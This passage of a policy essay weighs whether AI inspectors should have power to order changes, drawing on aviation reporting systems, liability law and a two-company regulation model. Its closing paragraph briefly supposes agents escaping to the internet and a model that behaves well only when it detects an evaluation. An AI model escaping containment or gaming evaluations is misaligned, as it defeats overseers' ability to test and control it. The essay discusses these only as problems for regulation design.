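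Missing records cause trouble for both sides. On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, privately briefed the heads of five large banks on an earlier version of Mythos. Ovais Rehman Shah notes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the meeting produced no written record. If hackers later break into one of those banks, its shareholders may claim that the directors ignored a warning, and neither side will have a document showing what the warning was. Shah acknowledges that officials might prefer to keep no record, because opponents can obtain written records in a lawsuit and because records create expectations that limit what an agency can do next time.

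Those limits help anyone who wants to challenge a decision. Lin could find retaliation because Hegseth and Trump had posted their reasons online and the Pentagon had recorded its reasons in a memo. If officials had instead phoned contractors and suggested they avoid Anthropic, the company might never have been able to prove why its customers were leaving.

Informal requests can also last indefinitely. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote to some banks asking them to pause their cryptocurrency business while it reviewed the risks. Because the requests were in writing, the agency's inspector general could examine them later, and found that the FDIC had not set a time for answering the banks' replies or told them what would end the review.

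Shah proposes that regulators give everyone at such a meeting a confidential written summary within a fixed time. This practice would also suit requests to AI developers. An official who asks a company to delay a model could send a page stating the concern, the evidence for it, what would resolve it and when the request expires. Writing the page would take an afternoon, and the company could show it to its board or, if necessary, to a judge.

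## Arguments for and against giving inspectors the power to direct

A legislature could openly give inspectors a limited power to order changes, so that they need not rely on the informal pressure officials used in 2026. The arguments against it are that inspectors may know less about the systems than developers do, that their orders may blur who is responsible for the results, that they would end up judging their own decisions, and that developers may be less candid with inspectors who can give them orders. The argument for it is that inspectors without this power may be ignored, slow or misled.

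### Who knows the system best

The simplest objection to letting inspectors give orders is that they know less than the developer.

1. A developer knows its models better than any inspector does.
2. Whoever knows a system best makes the best decisions about its safety.
3. Therefore the developer should make those decisions.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model may behave differently across a nearly unlimited range of inputs. Even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements). Lyons therefore thinks a government certificate might reduce some risks but would mostly give a false sense of security. The cost of getting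 one would also protect established companies from start-ups. Lyons prefers to rely on companies' own interest in avoiding disasters, and on lawsuits when they fail. The article's main example is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos after its own tests, without a government order.

The weakest premise is that the best-informed party makes the best decisions. A developer bears all the losses from a delay but only some of the losses from a disaster. Lawsuits cannot fully correct this, because a company with assets of $50 billion has little more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one. The point about hallucinations also suggests that developers don't know their models well enough to vouch for them. A law can exempt start-ups, as the FRONTIER Act does with its spending thresholds, but a growing company would then face the cost just as it began to catch up.

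The best reply for Lyons is that an inspector who knows less than the developer could make a system worse by choosing its safeguards. That is a good reason not to let inspectors choose designs, but a weaker reason not to let them stop a release. To stop a release, they would need to know only that the developer cannot show it has the danger under control.

### Who answers for a failed safeguard

1. Whoever chooses a safeguard should answer for it if it fails.
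2. An overseer that prescribes a safeguard has chosen it.
3. Victims can rarely make a public agency pay.
4. Therefore, when a prescribed safeguard fails, nobody answers for it.

American law supports the claim about agencies. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that victims of an airliner fire could not sue the government over how the FAA had certified the aircraft. The Court also protected some companies that follow official designs. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

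An inspector's order rarely replaces all of the developer's choices. A developer ordered to install a classifier still decides how to train it, what to add to it and whether to release the model at all. A statute can treat the order as a minimum and keep the developer liable for the rest. This arrangement becomes unfair if officials insist on a safeguard that the developer has told them is inferior. A rule like the one in *Boyle* would protect the developer, but only if it had given that warning. This condition would also encourage developers to be frank with officials.

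### Overseers that judge their own work

1. An overseer that prescribes a safeguard will later have to assess it.
2. People are reluctant to report that their own decisions were wrong.
3. Therefore an overseer that gives orders will assess the results less reliably.

Congress kept inspectors general out of running programmes for much the same reason. But the argument wrongly assumes that one body must do both jobs. In American aviation, the FAA writes the rules, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can criticise the FAA. An AI law could likewise have outsiders investigate when a prescribed safeguard fails.

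Taking away inspectors' power to give orders would not remove their conflict of interest, because an evaluator who has publicly called a model safe has a reputation to protect even without the power to stop its release. The conflict is therefore a stronger argument for adding a second assessor than for limiting the first one's powers.

### Whether people report less to an overseer that can act

1. Inspectors depend on what companies and their staff choose to tell them.
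2. People tell an overseer less if it can use the information against them.
3. The lost information matters more than the orders the overseer could give.
4. Therefore inspectors should not be able to give orders.

Aviation provides good evidence on this question. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the reporting system that followed, explains that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. The crew told United, which warned only its own pilots.

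The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975 and offered to waive discipline for people who reported mistakes, but pilots and air traffic controllers did not trust it. According to Eisenbraun (1980), *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA handed the scheme to NASA in 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. NASA had no power to punish anyone. Its staff removed names from the reports, with a target of 72 hours, and passed on a reporter's identity only in cases of crimes or accidents. Since the FAA had already offered to waive discipline, the move to NASA probably accounts for much of the increase. Immunity mattered too, since an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions had collapsed after the agency stopped offering it.

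Immunity also had a drawback. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, complained in 1979 that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had told its pilots to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. A congressman replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about them in time. Under the eventual compromise, immunity covered only the person who filed the report, and only if they had no earlier violation.

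Reporting continued after the change. NASA was receiving about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s, and AIN's *FAA Sees Trust Growing with Compliance Program* (2019) gives a later annual figure of more than 96,000. Part of that increase must be due to growth in air traffic.

Denmark had people report to the regulator itself. From August 2001 its law made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports, and barred them from prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, Denmark states in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. All three changes came at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Still, people evidently will report to a body with enforcement powers if the law limits how it can use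 the reports.

Both countries protected individuals from punishment, but neither stopped the regulator from ordering changes. Eisenbraun describes a pilot near Las Vegas whom controllers had assigned an altitude of 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. The pilot could report the problem freely because somebody else had to fix it. An AI company would have to pay for the remedy itself, and a long delay could cost it far more than a fine. The evidence therefore supports protecting engineers who speak to inspectors, but it is much less useful for predicting whether their employers would be equally open.

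A closer comparison is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for companies. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) explains that the agency forgoes penalties if a company reports an inadvertent violation before officials discover it, stops it immediately and develops a comprehensive fix that satisfies the agency. Companies that disclose must therefore make changes, yet AIN reports more than 2,000 submissions. Companies have a reason to disclose, since they risk a penalty if the FAA finds the violation first. An AI developer might disclose on similar terms, provided inspectors had a good chance of finding the problem in its logs.

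There is only scattered evidence from AI so far. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face breach, but the breach had an outside victim, so the company could hardly have expected to keep it secret. A dangerous result from an internal test would be a harder case because a company could more easily conceal it.

The claim that regulators lose more by missing information than by being unable to give orders is also doubtful, because reports are of little use unless somebody acts on them. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* points out that reviews have consistently found little evidence that incident reporting systems improved patient safety.

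### Findings that nobody has to act on

1. A developer will fix a problem only if ignoring it would cost more.
2. A finding alone costs the developer nothing.
3. Therefore developers will ignore findings unless inspectors can order changes.

A month before the White House issued its order on early access to models, Hatheway (2026) argued in the Tech Policy Press article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Hatheway also objected that the plan then being discussed would compromise the review's independence by having companies help design it. Lyons and Hatheway draw opposite lessons from Mythos. Hatheway argues that if the public is safe only because one company's executives chose to hold back a model, the public's safety depends on who runs the company.

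Hatheway proposes a network of independent research institutes, with their own computing power and stable funding, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. The institutes would be hard to build because nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. They also could not order changes, so their findings would have consequences only if customers, journalists, courts or legislators responded to them.

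The proposal therefore depends on rejecting the argument's weakest premise, that a finding alone does the company no harm. A published failure can lose a company customers and help people sue it. The best reply is that publicity works poorly when a risk falls on outsiders. A business that buys a coding model gains little if the model refuses to help criminals attack somebody else, so it may not switch suppliers over a bad result. The power to give orders also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank show.

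### The cost of a referral

1. Some dangers grow by the hour.
2. A second body needs time to understand what the inspectors have found.
3. Therefore inspectors should be able to act without referring the matter.

The value of having a second body review inspectors' alarms depends on how often inspectors are wrong. Suppose half of their alarms are false and each unnecessary halt costs a developer $20 million. A second body that caught 80% of the false alarms would save an average of $8 million per alarm (0.5 × 0.8 × $20 million). If a real danger does $1 million of damage an hour, each hour of review costs an average of $500,000 per alarm, so the review is worthwhile if it takes less than 16 hours. At $10 million an hour, it must take less than about an hour and a half. The 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act allows for a referral would be too long in either case.

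The argument depends on the danger continuing during the review, but the law can prevent that by letting inspectors halt the activity at once and send the case to a second body, which would confirm or cancel the halt within a few days. Defenders of wider powers could answer that some halts are dangerous, for instance if hospitals depend on the model, so inspectors may need to order a narrower change immediately. Even then, inspectors wouldn't need to choose the permanent safeguard.

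### Whether candour requires fear

1. A company is honest with an overseer only if it fears the consequences of hiding something.
2. Only a body that can order changes can create that fear.
3. Therefore only such a body will get honest cooperation.

NASA's experience suggests that a body can receive safety information without having the power to give orders. About 70% of the reports it received revealed human error, and people often admitted mistakes they had told nobody else about. But NASA's success depended partly on the FAA's powers, since immunity is worth having only if somebody could otherwise impose a penalty. Mills, a researcher who has studied the FAA's programmes, says in Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA* that companies have no incentive to disclose violations without the threat of a fine.

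A similar American programme for environmental violations supports this. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if officials had recently inspected or penalised them. However, more than 90% of the violations disclosed concerned reporting and record-keeping, so fear of enforcement may lead facilities to admit mostly minor violations and few expensive ones.

An overseer can also punish concealment without controlling engineering decisions. A law could impose large fines for false answers or destroyed logs and still leave every decision about the model to the developer or another agency.

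### When an order to one company changes another

For many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and a second, specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model what happens when a regulator sets a safety minimum for one or both companies. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2026.

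In the simplest version, the developer raises the product's safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. The companies divide the revenue, which is proportional to the final safety level. Each also pays a cost that grows with the square of its own contribution:

Developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. The table gives the results when r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies divide the revenue equally.

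| Required minimum | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each company contributes 0.25, for a total safety of 0.5. If the specialist must bring the product's safety up to 0.49, the developer can stop contributing, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist then nearly doubles its effort, but the product is slightly less safe. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce final safety by 24%. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by contributing as before.

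Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some minimum for the specialist alone will backfire. A minimum cannot backfire if it is at or above the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation. Suitable minimums for both companies can reverse the effect. In the table's last row, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than it would without regulation. Neither company would do this voluntarily, because the specialist moves last and would profit by cutting back after the developer had done its part, but binding rules let each rely on the other.

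The model assumes that both companies comply, that the regulator can measure safety perfectly on one scale, and that customers pay more for a safer product. If customers pay nothing extra to protect strangers, the companies may invest nothing in that protection, and a minimum could not reduce it further. The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer acknowledges that a medical software company cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. The developer's withdrawal could then do more harm than the model predicts.

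Laufer adds that the work does not show whether policymakers should use audits, liability or some other instrument, so it doesn't settle whether inspectors should give orders. It does affect how they would use that power. To avoid setting a safety minimum that backfires, they would have to know how safe the product would be without one, which would require inspecting both companies.

### Regulating procedures instead of models

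Officials might be able to describe how a careful company behaves even if they cannot specify how safe a model should be. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as organisations. The rules would cover companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, instead of models above a compute threshold.

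Critics of compute thresholds argue that compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a 2024 California bill, though it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Some dangers don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or two fairly safe models might be dangerous in combination. And if a dangerous property brought a model under regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

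Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore focus the rules on a company's procedures and activities. A developer might have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities it had found, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a "new" model. It might also have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire auditors before risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these duties, and they accept that intensive oversight like that of nuclear plants would also fit their framework. They concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller companies, a spending threshold would miss those companies' models.

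Some procedural duties, such as appointing a risk officer, leave a developer free to build any model it likes. Others constrain its engineering. Suppose a rule forbids a training run to continue until a separate team has reviewed the latest checkpoint. If each review takes two days, a company that saves a checkpoint every day must save fewer of them or train much more slowly. Procedural rules regulate how a model is made instead of the finished model, so officials don't have to know which safeguard works. But a company could follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model.

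### Positions between joining and separating

A legislature could put inspectors and the officials who issue orders in separate divisions of one agency. It could also copy aviation's rule barring the FAA from seeking, and NASA from giving it, information that would identify anyone involved in a report. An exception for imminent danger would let inspectors pass on urgent findings. These barriers would help engineers speak freely but would do little for their employers, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident would often reveal which company it came from. A barrier inside one agency is also easier to remove than one between two agencies, because both divisions answer to the same head.

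Inspectors could instead have the power to stop an activity but not to tell the developer how to change it. This deals with emergencies and leaves the developer responsible for the design. However, inspectors may hesitate to use such a drastic power, and their conditions for letting the activity resume can amount to a design rule, as happened with Fable's classifier. Inspectors would hesitate less, and have less scope for abuse, if a halt expired after ten days unless another body renewed it.

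Inspectors could instead require a remedy without choosing it, as the FAA's disclosure programme and British improvement notices do. The developer would use its own knowledge and remain answerable for the result. However, an inspector could keep rejecting proposals until the company offers the one the inspector wanted. The order could prevent this by stating the danger and the test that a remedy must pass. For example, an order about escaping agents might require that none reach the internet in 10,000 attempts devised by outside testers. Inspectors could not write such a clear test for a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation. They would have to accept the developer's judgement or impose their own.
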